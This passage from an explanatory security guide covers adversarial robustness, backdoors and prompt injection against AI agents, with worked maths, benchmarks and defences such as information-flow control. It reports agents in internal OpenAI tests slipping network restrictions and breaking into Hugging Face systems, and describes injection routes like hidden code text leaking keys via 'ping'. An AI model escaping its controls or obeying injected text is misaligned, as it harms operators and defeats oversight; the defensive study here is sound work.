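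0.01 × 0.12 / (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.12%

or about 1 in 800. If the attacker used a kind of trigger that the scanner never finds, the chance is still 1%. The buyer does not know which figure applies.

Agencies recommend trusted sources because the supplier knows details that a customer can't recover from the finished model, such as who had access to the training data and how the random numbers used in training were generated. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest replacing some of this trust with a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program using random numbers provided by the customer. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The method also doesn't suit customers who want the supplier to decide how to train the model, rather than just rent them computing power.

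An honest supplier may have unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data, and the agencies accept that using trusted sources does not eliminate the risk. Where a backdoor would do serious harm, a safeguard outside the model is more useful than another scan. For example, the operator of the licence-plate reader could have someone check every photograph in which the reader found no plate, which would catch the criminals' cars whatever mark they used.

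## How is a model made robust against manipulated inputs?

A model without a backdoor is still vulnerable to evasion, in which an attacker manipulates the input. The AIVD mentions adversarial training, input detectors and red teaming as defences, along with NULL labelling, which it does not explain.

### How tiny changes add up

The spammers described earlier fooled a filter by adding three words with large negative weights. An attacker altering a picture can instead change thousands of pixel values slightly.

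A simple classifier might decide whether a small colour picture shows a stop sign. The picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and labels the picture a stop sign if the total is above zero. In this example, every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and one picture scores +1.

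The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Computers usually store colours in 256 levels, so this is a shift of eight levels, which people hardly notice. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0006, but together they lower it by

3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.93

The score falls from +1 to −0.93, and the classifier no longer recognises the sign. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.03. A model can therefore classify grainy pictures well and still fail against an attacker.

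Unlike this classifier, neural networks are nonlinear, but they behave almost linearly for small changes to the input. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (Kalidasu and Ganapathy, 2026) credits Goodfellow and colleagues with showing that evasion attacks exploit this. The attacker uses the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the input in place of the weights, because it gives the direction in which to change each input value.

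### The attack as a search

Researchers usually define evasion as a search for the worst input within a set distance of the original. If f is the model, x the input, y the right answer and L the loss, the attacker looks for the change δ that gives

max L(f(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the limit. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer instead makes the loss for that answer as small as possible. There are several ways to measure size, and the stop sign classifier needs a different minimum change under each:

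| Measure | What it limits | Smallest change that defeats the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | The largest change to any one value | About 4.2 levels out of 255, for every value |
| ℓ2 | The square root of the sum of the squared changes | 0.90 |
| ℓ0 | The number of values changed | At least 50 of the 3,072 values |

The ℓ2 figure is the score divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector, here 1/1.11. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives this formula for linear classifiers.

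The limit is a proxy for whether a person would still give the right answer. It is easy to calculate with, but it poorly fits the AIVD's example of a post-it note on a road sign. The note changes a few pixels by far more than 8/255, so a model that withstands every change within the limit may still misread the sign.

Attackers do not always need access to a model, so keeping its weights secret gives limited protection. Inputs that fool one model often fool another that does the same task. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, built their own model from 150 labelled pictures of handwritten digits and never queried the target. When they could change up to 20% of the pixels, 78% of the inputs that made their own model give a chosen wrong digit also made the target give that digit.

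### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it and teach it the right answers to the manipulated inputs. They look for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss when the attacker always makes the worst permitted change:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In one training step for a classifier with two inputs and weights of 0.4 and 4, the loss is the amount by which a positive example's score falls short of 1.

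1. The program takes a positive example with the values 1.0 and 0.1. Its score is 0.4 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.8, so the loss is 0.2.
2. It searches for the worst input when each value may change by up to 0.2. Both weights are positive, so it lowers both values, to 0.8 and −0.1. The score is now −0.08, which is a wrong answer, and the loss is 1.08.
3. It adjusts the weights to reduce this larger loss. With this loss function, that means adding a fraction of the manipulated input to the weights. If the fraction is a quarter, the weights become 0.6 and 3.975.
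4. The manipulated input now scores 0.08, which is right again. The program moves on to the next example and searches afresh, because the worst input depends on the new weights.

Adversarial training raised the first weight because the first value stays positive whatever the attacker does within the limit, and lowered the second because the attacker can turn 0.1 into −0.1. Ordinary training on the original example would have raised both. Adversarial training teaches a model to rely less on evidence that is useful but easy to manipulate, which helps explain why robust models tend to do worse on ordinary inputs.

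The program searches for a neural network's worst input in small steps that each raise the loss, because it cannot calculate that input directly from the weights. It trims the change to the input whenever the change exceeds the limit. With ten steps per example, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. The search can also miss the worst input, so adversarial training does not guarantee robustness.

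Hosseini and colleagues cite an early experiment in which adversarial training cut the error rate on manipulated inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on clean inputs was below 1%, though, so an attacker could still cause many more mistakes than would normally occur.

### What the best models achieve

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each pixel's colour values by up to 8/255 of their range. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly after a standard set of strong attacks.

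| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Early adversarially trained model (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leading model of October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best model (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The attacks overturn all of the undefended model's correct answers and about one in five of the best model's. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published in June, still listed that model first. In July, Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) found no entry on the leaderboard newer than 2024, so either progress has slowed or researchers have lost interest in the test. On a harder version with 100 categories, the best model in the RobustBench ranking has an ordinary accuracy of 75.22% but a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

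Defences tested only against fixed attacks often fail when the attacker adapts to them. RobustBench therefore also records the lowest score anyone has obtained for a model, which reduced one entry from 71.28% to 64.20% and another from 18.50% to 7.40%. Even the 73.71% figure is best read as an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it.

### Does adversarial training improve accuracy or resist poisoning?

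In the eight-country guidance of March 2026, NCSC-NZ says that adversarial training makes a model more resistant to poisoned data and adversarial techniques, and can improve its overall performance. The agencies cite no evidence for either claim.

The claim about performance is rarely true. Bunzel compared 184 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Depending on the benchmark, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on normal pictures. Only two were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by at most 0.4 points. About half of the comparisons used a similar design rather than the same one, but the average loss was still 4 to 14 points when only exact matches were counted.

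Defending a model reduces its accuracy on unmanipulated images by more than the leaderboard suggests. The leaderboard's most robust model is only 1.1 points less accurate than the undefended one, but it is a much larger network, and its developers trained it on 300 million extra synthetic images. The best ordinary models reach 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so when nobody is attacking, the most robust model makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes as the best ordinary models.

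Hosseini and colleagues found a small gain in one case, where one form of adversarial training raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.35% to 99.39%, or four more correct answers in 10,000. On German traffic signs, the same method lowered accuracy from 97.77% to 96.80%, or about 120 more mistakes in 12,630 pictures.

The agencies may mean something slightly different from the usual method, which manipulates existing examples using the model's own gradient. They describe a second, "adversarial" model that creates extra training data. Extra data may well improve a model, but developers can get that benefit without searching for worst cases.

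There is less reason to expect adversarial training to protect a model against poisoned data, because it changes the input and keeps the label. If someone has labelled a picture of a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the training also teaches the model to answer "speed limit" for slightly altered versions of that picture, which could entrench the mistake. Backdoors can also survive adversarial training, as the 2024 experiments mentioned earlier showed. The NCSC is more cautious than the joint guidance it co-signed. It says researchers have tested techniques against poisoned data mainly in academia, and suggests these techniques only as a last resort for organisations that must use untrusted data.

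Protection against evasion is also narrow. A model trained against small changes to every pixel has not been trained against large changes to a few. *Auto-ART* reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points for ten robust models (*Auto-ART*, 2026), presumably the accuracy they lose when the attacker may choose between several measures of distance. Before paying for adversarial training, an organisation should therefore work out which changes an attacker could realistically make. For example, if the attacker can only put stickers on signs, high accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel is weak evidence of safety.

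### Letting the model refuse

A model does not have to answer every input. Hosseini and colleagues proposed NULL labelling, in which the model has an extra answer, NULL, for inputs it should reject. They train it in three steps:

1. They train the model on clean pictures for a short time, so that the attacks in the next steps are realistic.
2. They measure how easily changes of different sizes fool it. If changing up to 5% of the pixels is enough to fool it on 70% of pictures, say, a picture with that much change gets a NULL probability of 70%.
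3. They continue training on a mixture of clean and manipulated pictures. For the manipulated ones, the target includes the NULL probability from step 2.

The target for a clean stop sign is 60% "stop" and 40% spread over the 42 other traffic signs, since a less certain target helps the model generalise. With a NULL probability of 70%, the target becomes 70% NULL, 18% "stop" and 12% other signs. The gradual scale matters because real pictures always differ a little from the training data, and a model that rejected every slightly different picture would be useless.

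In tests with inputs made on another model, none of the manipulated digits fooled the NULL model. On traffic signs, attacks that changed a few pixels almost never worked, and attacks that slightly changed every pixel worked less than 10% of the time. Accuracy on clean traffic signs fell by only 0.4 points. But the images were tiny, and the team tested only attackers who could not see the weights, so the results give little evidence of how the model would hold up against an attacker who has a copy of it.

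Hosseini and colleagues count a NULL answer as a failed attack because it warns the owner. That makes sense for a medical scan, which a doctor can repeat, but less so for the AIVD's licence-plate reader. The criminals there only want to pass unrecognised, so a rejected picture serves them as well as a misread one unless somebody looks at it.

A detector does the same job outside the model. The simplest kind, which the NCSC lists among its options, checks how confident the model is. A classifier turns its scores z into probabilities with the softmax formula

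pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the top answer a probability of 94%, while scores of 1.5, 1 and 0.8 give it only 48%. A detector that flags inputs whose top probability is below 60% would flag the second input. This method catches many inputs that are unusual but not manipulated, but Hosseini and colleagues point out that manipulated inputs can make a model give a wrong answer a very high probability.

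Developers can also train a separate network to recognise manipulated inputs, but an attacker may find inputs that fool both networks. False alarms are also a problem. If a car reads 1,000 genuine signs a day and its detector wrongly flags 1% of them, the driver gets ten false warnings a day and will probably soon ignore them.

The NCSC also suggests cleaning inputs before the model sees them. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail that people hardly notice, which sometimes removes the attacker's changes. According to Hosseini and colleagues, such filters make attacks harder but not impossible, and they usually reduce accuracy somewhat on clean pictures.

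### A guarantee from random noise

None of these measures comes with a proof that an attack will fail. Cohen and colleagues developed one for randomised smoothing, a method that turns any classifier into one whose answer is guaranteed not to change under small enough manipulations. The smoothed classifier adds different random noise to many copies of an input and gives the answer that the original classifier gives most often for those copies. A small manipulation has little effect because the noise masks it.

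Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer under noise and p_B that of the runner-up. The answer cannot change as long as the ℓ2 size of the manipulation is below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier answers "stop sign" for 930 of 1,000 noisy copies. With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of that answer is at least about 90%, so the runner-up's is at most about 10%, and R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. Within that radius, an attacker could change 100 values by about 16 levels each, or 1,000 values by about 5, without changing the answer.

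The guarantee costs accuracy. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy in their results is the share of photographs for which the answer is right and provably stays the same within the radius:

| Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
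| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several later studies that found this trade-off inherent in smoothed models. The method is also slow, because each answer in the example takes 1,000 runs of the model instead of one. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls this the method's main weakness.

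These radii are small for full-size photographs. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and shifting each by 8/255 of its range gives a change with an ℓ2 size of about 12, four times the largest radius in the table. A sticker that covers 1% of the photograph and changes the values there by half their range has a size of about 19. Other proofs cover changes of up to 8/255 to every value, but a model on RobustBench with such a proof for 32.24% of the CIFAR-10 pictures classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

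The guarantee also does not cover whether the original answer was right. If the model has a backdoor and the input contains the trigger, smoothing may certify the attacker's answer. Distance between pictures also has no obvious counterpart for prompt injection, where the attacker can add whole sentences.

### Signs, number plates and cars seen from above

Outside the laboratory, an attacker usually can't edit a camera's image and has to change the scene instead. Light, distance and angle then affect how both the manipulation and the object appear in the image. *AdvScene* (2026) treats the success of a printed pattern as a function of viewpoint, distance and surroundings, so a single success rate can be misleading.

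*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four commercial car models against published attacks meant to hide stop signs and speed limit signs. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect, but the other two worked every time and would have left drivers with no protection. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

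*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested printed patterns meant to hide cars from an aerial camera. The arrangement that worked best in simulation lowered the detector's confidence by up to 85.51%, but a different arrangement worked best outdoors. Developers who test only in simulation may therefore prepare for the wrong attack.

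Kalidasu and Ganapathy attacked an open-source licence-plate reader using a printed pattern that did not cover or alter the plate. In the best conditions, the pattern reduced the reader's accuracy by 60%, and in 18% of cases the reader returned a different plate number they had chosen. The attack cost less than $100, and commercial AI coding assistants wrote all the software. But the researchers assumed that the attacker has the reader's weights and code, and they designed the pattern for one car and one plate.

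With the same access, the criminal organisation in the AIVD's example would not need an accomplice to plant a backdoor. The manual check suggested earlier, of photographs without a recognised plate, would catch many of these cars too, but not those whose plates the plate reader misread as another car's. The operator could catch those by comparing the car's make and colour with the registration records.

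### Red teaming

Red teaming can reveal such weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. According to TNO's *Cybersecure AI*, testers subtly alter pictures to test image classifiers and write adversarial prompts to test language models. The NCSC accepts that not every organisation can afford a dedicated team, and recommends that those without one at least think like an attacker regularly and before key design decisions. It also lists free tools that try known attacks automatically.

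The organisation must first choose between white-box and black-box testing. A white-box test usually finds more in the same time, and a failure to break the model is more reassuring because the testers had full access to it. A black-box test gives a better idea of what an outsider could do today, but its results lose much of their value if the weights leak.

The scope should include the whole system, because other components can weaken or strengthen an attack. Wang and colleagues found that commercial cars commonly remember a sign once they have detected it, until they have driven past it. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to fool the model at every moment when it could detect the sign. If an attack works 90% of the time at any one moment, and there are 20 independent moments, it hides the sign from the car with a probability of only

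0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

In reality, successive camera images are similar, so the figure would probably be higher. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because a single success is enough. An attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment would succeed at least once in 20 moments with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

The team also has to define a successful attack before it starts. Some attacks that Wang and colleagues re-examined had success rates of about 50% to 90% when measured by individual images. The rates fell to 6.6% or less when they counted only cases in which the car never registered the sign. The second measure is more useful to a car maker because it describes what the driver would experience.

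If a team tries an attack 30 times under varying conditions and never succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5% (at 95% confidence). After 300 attempts without success, the limit is about 1%. Both figures apply only to the attacks and conditions the team tried. Cohen and colleagues say that, for defences without a proof, one can conclude only that a specific attack failed. A red team's report should therefore list what the team knew, what it tried and how long it spent, so that readers can judge how thorough the testing was.

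The result also applies only until the model is next trained, so the retesting described earlier should include automated attacks. The NCSC warns that a retrained model may answer differently, particularly on inputs near the limits of what the old model could handle, and those are the inputs an attacker looks for.

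## What protects a language model that cannot separate instructions from data?

Adversarial training and smoothing assume small changes to an input, but a prompt injection can be an ordinary, readable sentence in an email.

### One stream of text

Suppose an employee of a housing association has an AI assistant that can read her mailbox, search the shared files, edit her calendar and send emails. She asks it to summarise her new emails. The application gives the model a single text containing perhaps 300 tokens of instructions from the developer, 10 from the employee and 4,000 from the emails. The model receives all 4,310 tokens as one sequence and predicts what comes next.

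Developers usually put markers between instructions and data. But the markers are also tokens, and the model has only learned from examples to treat the text after them differently. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, point out that a model turns each token into a list of numbers in the same way wherever the token came from. For example, the word "send" starts as the same list in the developer's instructions and in a stranger's email.

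If an email to an employee asks any AI assistant to forward the tenant list to an outside address, the employee's assistant may respond as if the employee had asked. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker writes text that the assistant will process but never uses the assistant. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the conversation, as when a customer tries to talk a shop's chatbot into an unauthorised discount. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with demonstrating indirect injection against several applications already in use. Indirect injection is especially dangerous for agents because they routinely read other people's text, and the attacker gains the use of someone else's access rights.

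To send an email, the model must output a request in a fixed format, such as "send this text to this address", which the application then carries out or rejects. A defence can therefore work on what the model reads, on the model itself, or on its requests.

### Why prompt injection is not like SQL injection

Security engineers have previously dealt with data being treated as instructions. A website might look up an order by inserting the customer's text into a command written in SQL, the language most databases use. If that text contains SQL, the database may run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the database a command with a placeholder and supplying the customer's text separately, so the database treats the text as a value.

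David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC, 8 December 2025) that language models will probably never have a fix for prompt injection equivalent to the one databases have for SQL injection. A database handles commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce a boundary between them. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such boundary. Developers can train it to prioritise the operator's instructions, mark outside text as data or try to detect attacks, but all these methods try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

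David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its own rights on their behalf. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software but not in a language model. Developers should therefore aim to make attacks less likely and limit their damage, and an organisation that cannot accept the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the task. David C fears a wave of breaches like those caused by SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them.

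Pant and colleagues give part of this argument a mathematical form. Suppose a program examines the model's internal numbers for a piece of text and guesses whether the text came from the operator or an outsider, when both are equally likely. Its error rate cannot be lower than

½ × (1 − TV)

Here TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if both sources produce the same distribution of numbers and 1 if their numbers never overlap. If TV is 0.98, even the best possible program misidentifies the source 1% of the time. The paper uses this to prove that nothing inside a model that processes both kinds of text together can guarantee perfect protection. The proof assumes that the numbers overlap in a working model, which is plausible but not certain, and it does not predict how often real attacks succeed. It also does not apply when a program outside the model authorises the model's actions.

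### How often attacks succeed

The models of 2026 have quickly become better at resisting attacks, but even a model that resists nearly all of them is not guaranteed to resist every one. The figures below come from Anthropic's tests of its Claude models. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported the others.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
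|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding environment | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% after 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.8 | General test by the security company Gray Swan | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | The same | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
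| Opus 5 | Browsing the web in Anthropic's own software | 0% in 129 scenarios |

The setting and the number of attempts matter as much as the model. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 86% of attacks would succeed within ten tries. The measured rate is lower than that even after 200 tries, which suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some situations and never in others. An attacker therefore gains more by looking for a situation where the model is vulnerable than by repeating one message.

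Opus 5's result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is impressive, but the true success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). The result also applies only to Anthropic's own browser software, so a company that connects the model to its own mailbox has to test that combination separately.

As with image classifiers, results against a fixed list of attacks can mislead. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite a study of twelve published defences, most of which had been reported to stop nearly all attacks. When that study's researchers tailored attacks to each defence, they got through most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

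Filters that look for malicious text can also reduce how many ordinary tasks a model completes. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested one such filter, PIGuard, on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a frontier model that already withstood more than 90% of the standard attacks. The filter stopped the rest, but the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

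Attacks are also more likely to succeed when the user's request leaves the choice of action open ("deal with my emails") than when it is fully specified ("list the senders of my new emails"). In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time with open-ended requests and 13.9% of the time with fully specified ones.

### Putting the boundary outside the model

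Some researchers accept the NCSC's diagnosis but take more hope from the history of SQL injection. Narisetty and colleagues note that engineers defeated it by fixing the structure of the query in advance, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious queries, and that a similar structure can surround a model even if it cannot exist inside one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan and several universities, compares the model to an untrusted program. The model may request anything, but a small, predictable program outside it checks every request against a written policy.

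The disagreement with the NCSC is mostly about how much protection to expect. The NCSC's David C also wants safeguards that do not depend on a language model. He recommends *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), whose main rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. This limits what the agent can do, but guarantees that untrusted text cannot trigger particular actions.

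Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe such a design, Microsoft's FIDES. In the housing association's assistant, it would work roughly like this:

1. The application labels the employee's request as trusted and the emails as untrusted. It also labels each email with the people who may read it.
2. Combined information gets the stricter label. If Ana, Ben and Chris may read one email but only Ana and Ben another, a summary of both may go only to Ana and Ben.
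3. The main model does not see the emails. The application stores them and gives the model only names such as "email_1", which it can use in its requests.
4. If the main model needs a fact from an email, a second model with no tools reads the email and answers in a fixed form, such as a date or "yes" or "no".
5. Before carrying out a request, an ordinary program checks the labels. If untrusted text has reached the main model, the program refuses to send anything to an outside address, however convincing the text was.

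With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a public test for agents. Attacks succeeded when the policy checks were off, so the protection came from the checks rather than from hiding the emails. Without the checks, FIDES's extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. With them on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a simpler agent, presumably because the simpler agent reads everything directly and then loses permission to act. These results are for GPT-4o, which is much older than the models now in use.

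The cost is clearer in Narisetty and colleagues' test of Progent, a defence that organisations can add to an existing agent. A language model writes rules for each task, such as which tools the agent may use and with what inputs, and an ordinary program enforces them. The team, from a company that develops security tools for agents, ran part of AgentDojo three times with a small open model:

| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded, without and with Progent | Tasks completed under attack, without and with Progent |
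|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0%, 1.9% | 31.9%, 31.9% |
| Slack messages | 58.3%, 10.8% | 47.5%, 20.8% |
| Email, calendar and files | 0%, 0% | 56.3%, 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8%, 4.2% | 45.2%, 27.1% |

On average, Progent stopped five-sixths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it also reduced completed work by 40%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model. The results varied widely. In banking, the protection did not reduce the number of completed tasks, while in the last group it halved the work done and prevented no attacks. An organisation should therefore measure both the attacks prevented and the work completed on its own tasks.

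The team also tried to trick the model that writes Progent's rules into loosening them, by presenting the malicious action as a harmless, approved step. Only 2.6% of these attacks succeeded, possibly because the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to follow the malicious instruction. The low rate is therefore weak evidence about what a skilled attacker could do.

An outside check works only if it covers every route. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running "ping", which tests a network connection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how text hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and leak them through the address lookup that "ping" performs. All eleven attacks the paper examines involved information reaching a place it should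 not have.

A capable agent may also find such gaps without an attacker. In internal tests at OpenAI, agents with some safeguards switched off got around network restrictions through a shared software package service, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Critics take such incidents as evidence that outside controls will not hold increasingly capable models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the break-in to incomplete controls, since the package service could make internet requests for the agents. That is a fair explanation of this incident, but it means defenders have to find every gap before the agent does.

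### The joint guidance of April 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) brings many of these measures together. The US agencies CISA and the NSA and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-authored it. The NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 30 April, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published its edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in July.

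The agencies' general advice is strict. Organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They should also consider whether a simpler solution would do, including dropping a task of little value. The agencies divide the risks into five classes and illustrate each with a scenario:

| Risk class | Scenario | Some recommended measures |
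|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker compromises a minor tool, inherits a purchasing agent's broad rights and approves payments | Minimum rights, temporary credentials for high-impact actions |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions checked only at start-up, so a compromised component can reach customer accounts | A fresh check for every request, barriers between agents |
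| Behaviour | A malicious insider asks an agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them | Explicit prohibitions, human approval before deletion |
| Structural | Agents keep handing tasks to each other until the system is overloaded, then choose a malicious tool that spreads false information | Approved lists of tools, limits on resources, isolation |
| Accountability | Several agents together make a wrong payment, and nobody can establish which one caused it | Combined logs, a named person responsible for errors |

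Each agent should have its own identity with its own cryptographic keys, and the system should reject any agent that is not on a register. If agents share a key, someone who steals it can act as any of them, and the logs will not show which one was involved. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies give resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records as examples. Agents should not be able to write to the logs that record their actions.

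The agencies also advise starting with limited access, extending an agent's independence gradually, and keeping the ability to return to an earlier version. Until security methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should value reversibility and containment above efficiency.

The guidance makes more than 100 recommendations but barely indicates which matter most. Some are much weaker than others. For example, the agencies suggest a second agent that checks new tasks against the organisation's policy, but an injected sentence may influence that agent too. They describe input controls, including injection filters, as only a partial remedy. A small organisation would probably do best to start by restricting the model's access rights, because the model cannot use a right it lacks, even if an injection fully succeeds.

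### The email assistant with fewer powers

Under the agencies' strictest rule, the housing association should not use an assistant on a mailbox that contains tenants' private details. If it does so anyway, it can at least give the assistant its own account instead of the employee's password. That account might let the assistant read new emails and draft replies, but not open the tenant files or delete anything. Administrators could then block the assistant without locking out the employee.

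David C cites a rule for deciding which rights are safe, taken from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its rights should drop to that person's. Strangers may not search the association's files, so the assistant should not be able to search them while it processes strangers' emails.

One way to apply the rule is to split the assistant in two. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested a design in which one agent reads emails but cannot send any, and another can send emails but never sees the original text. Of 22,899 attacks on a single agent, 649 succeeded. Only two of those 649 still worked after the split, and none did when the first agent also had to pass on its findings in fixed fields, such as sender, subject and summary. However, the 649 attacks were selected because they worked against a single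 agent, and an attacker who knew about the split would write different ones.

The association can require the employee's approval for emails to outsiders. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests tire people out, and an attacker can also try to deceive the person who approves. If the assistant prepares 40 emails a day and five are for outsiders, asking her about only those five makes her more likely to read each one properly. The application should show her the actual recipient and attachments, since an injected sentence could affect the model's description of the email.

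Logs of the assistant's inputs, outputs and requests help staff notice an attack in progress. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, so a series of refused requests may be an early warning.

| What the stranger's email tries to achieve | What stands in the way | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Send the tenant list to an outsider | No access to the file, approval for outside recipients | Private details in other emails leak if the employee approves without looking |
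| Delete emails | No right to delete | Nothing, if the rights are set correctly |
| Add a false appointment | Approval, if the association requires it | A plausible appointment gets through |
| Put a false bank account number in the summary | Nothing, because the assistant takes no action | The employee pays the wrong account |

The false appointment is hard to prevent because the employee wants meeting requests to change her calendar. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks, where untrusted text has to cause an action, the deepest open problem in this field. The false account number is an old fraud, but it may be more convincing in the assistant's summary than in a stranger's email. For payments, the association still needs a rule outside the AI system, such as calling the supplier on a known number before changing an account number.

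Labels can also be wrong from the start. If a stranger persuades the employee to copy a paragraph into her own request, the application will treat the paragraph as her instruction.

### The theft from Binance

In late October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Binance said the attack involved a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the company's own AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets, according to *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026).

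An attacker who has taken over an employee's account can often hijack an AI tool without prompt injection, by giving it instructions as if they were the legitimate user. Labels that mark the user's input as trusted will not help, but limits on the tool's own permissions and approvals by a second person still apply.

The fake interview and the tampered developer tool would have been possible without AI, since a fake interview deceives a person and a tampered download infects an ordinary computer. A company that secured only its AI tools would have remained vulnerable to both attacks.

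The joint guidance, published six months earlier, uses a purchasing agent to illustrate the same danger of a trusted internal tool with more access than its task requires. Narrower rights for Binance's tool might have kept the attackers away from the wallet engineers' devices or forced them to take a slower, more visible route. But the attackers had prepared for months and might well have found another way in. Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026).

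## How are a model and its training data protected from copying and reconstruction?

Some attackers want to take something out of an AI system rather than make it misbehave. They may be after the model, which can be the most expensive thing its owner has made, or after private records in the training data. Five attacks do this, and they need different kinds of access:

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
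|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | The file itself, through a break-in, an insider or a stolen device | The whole model |
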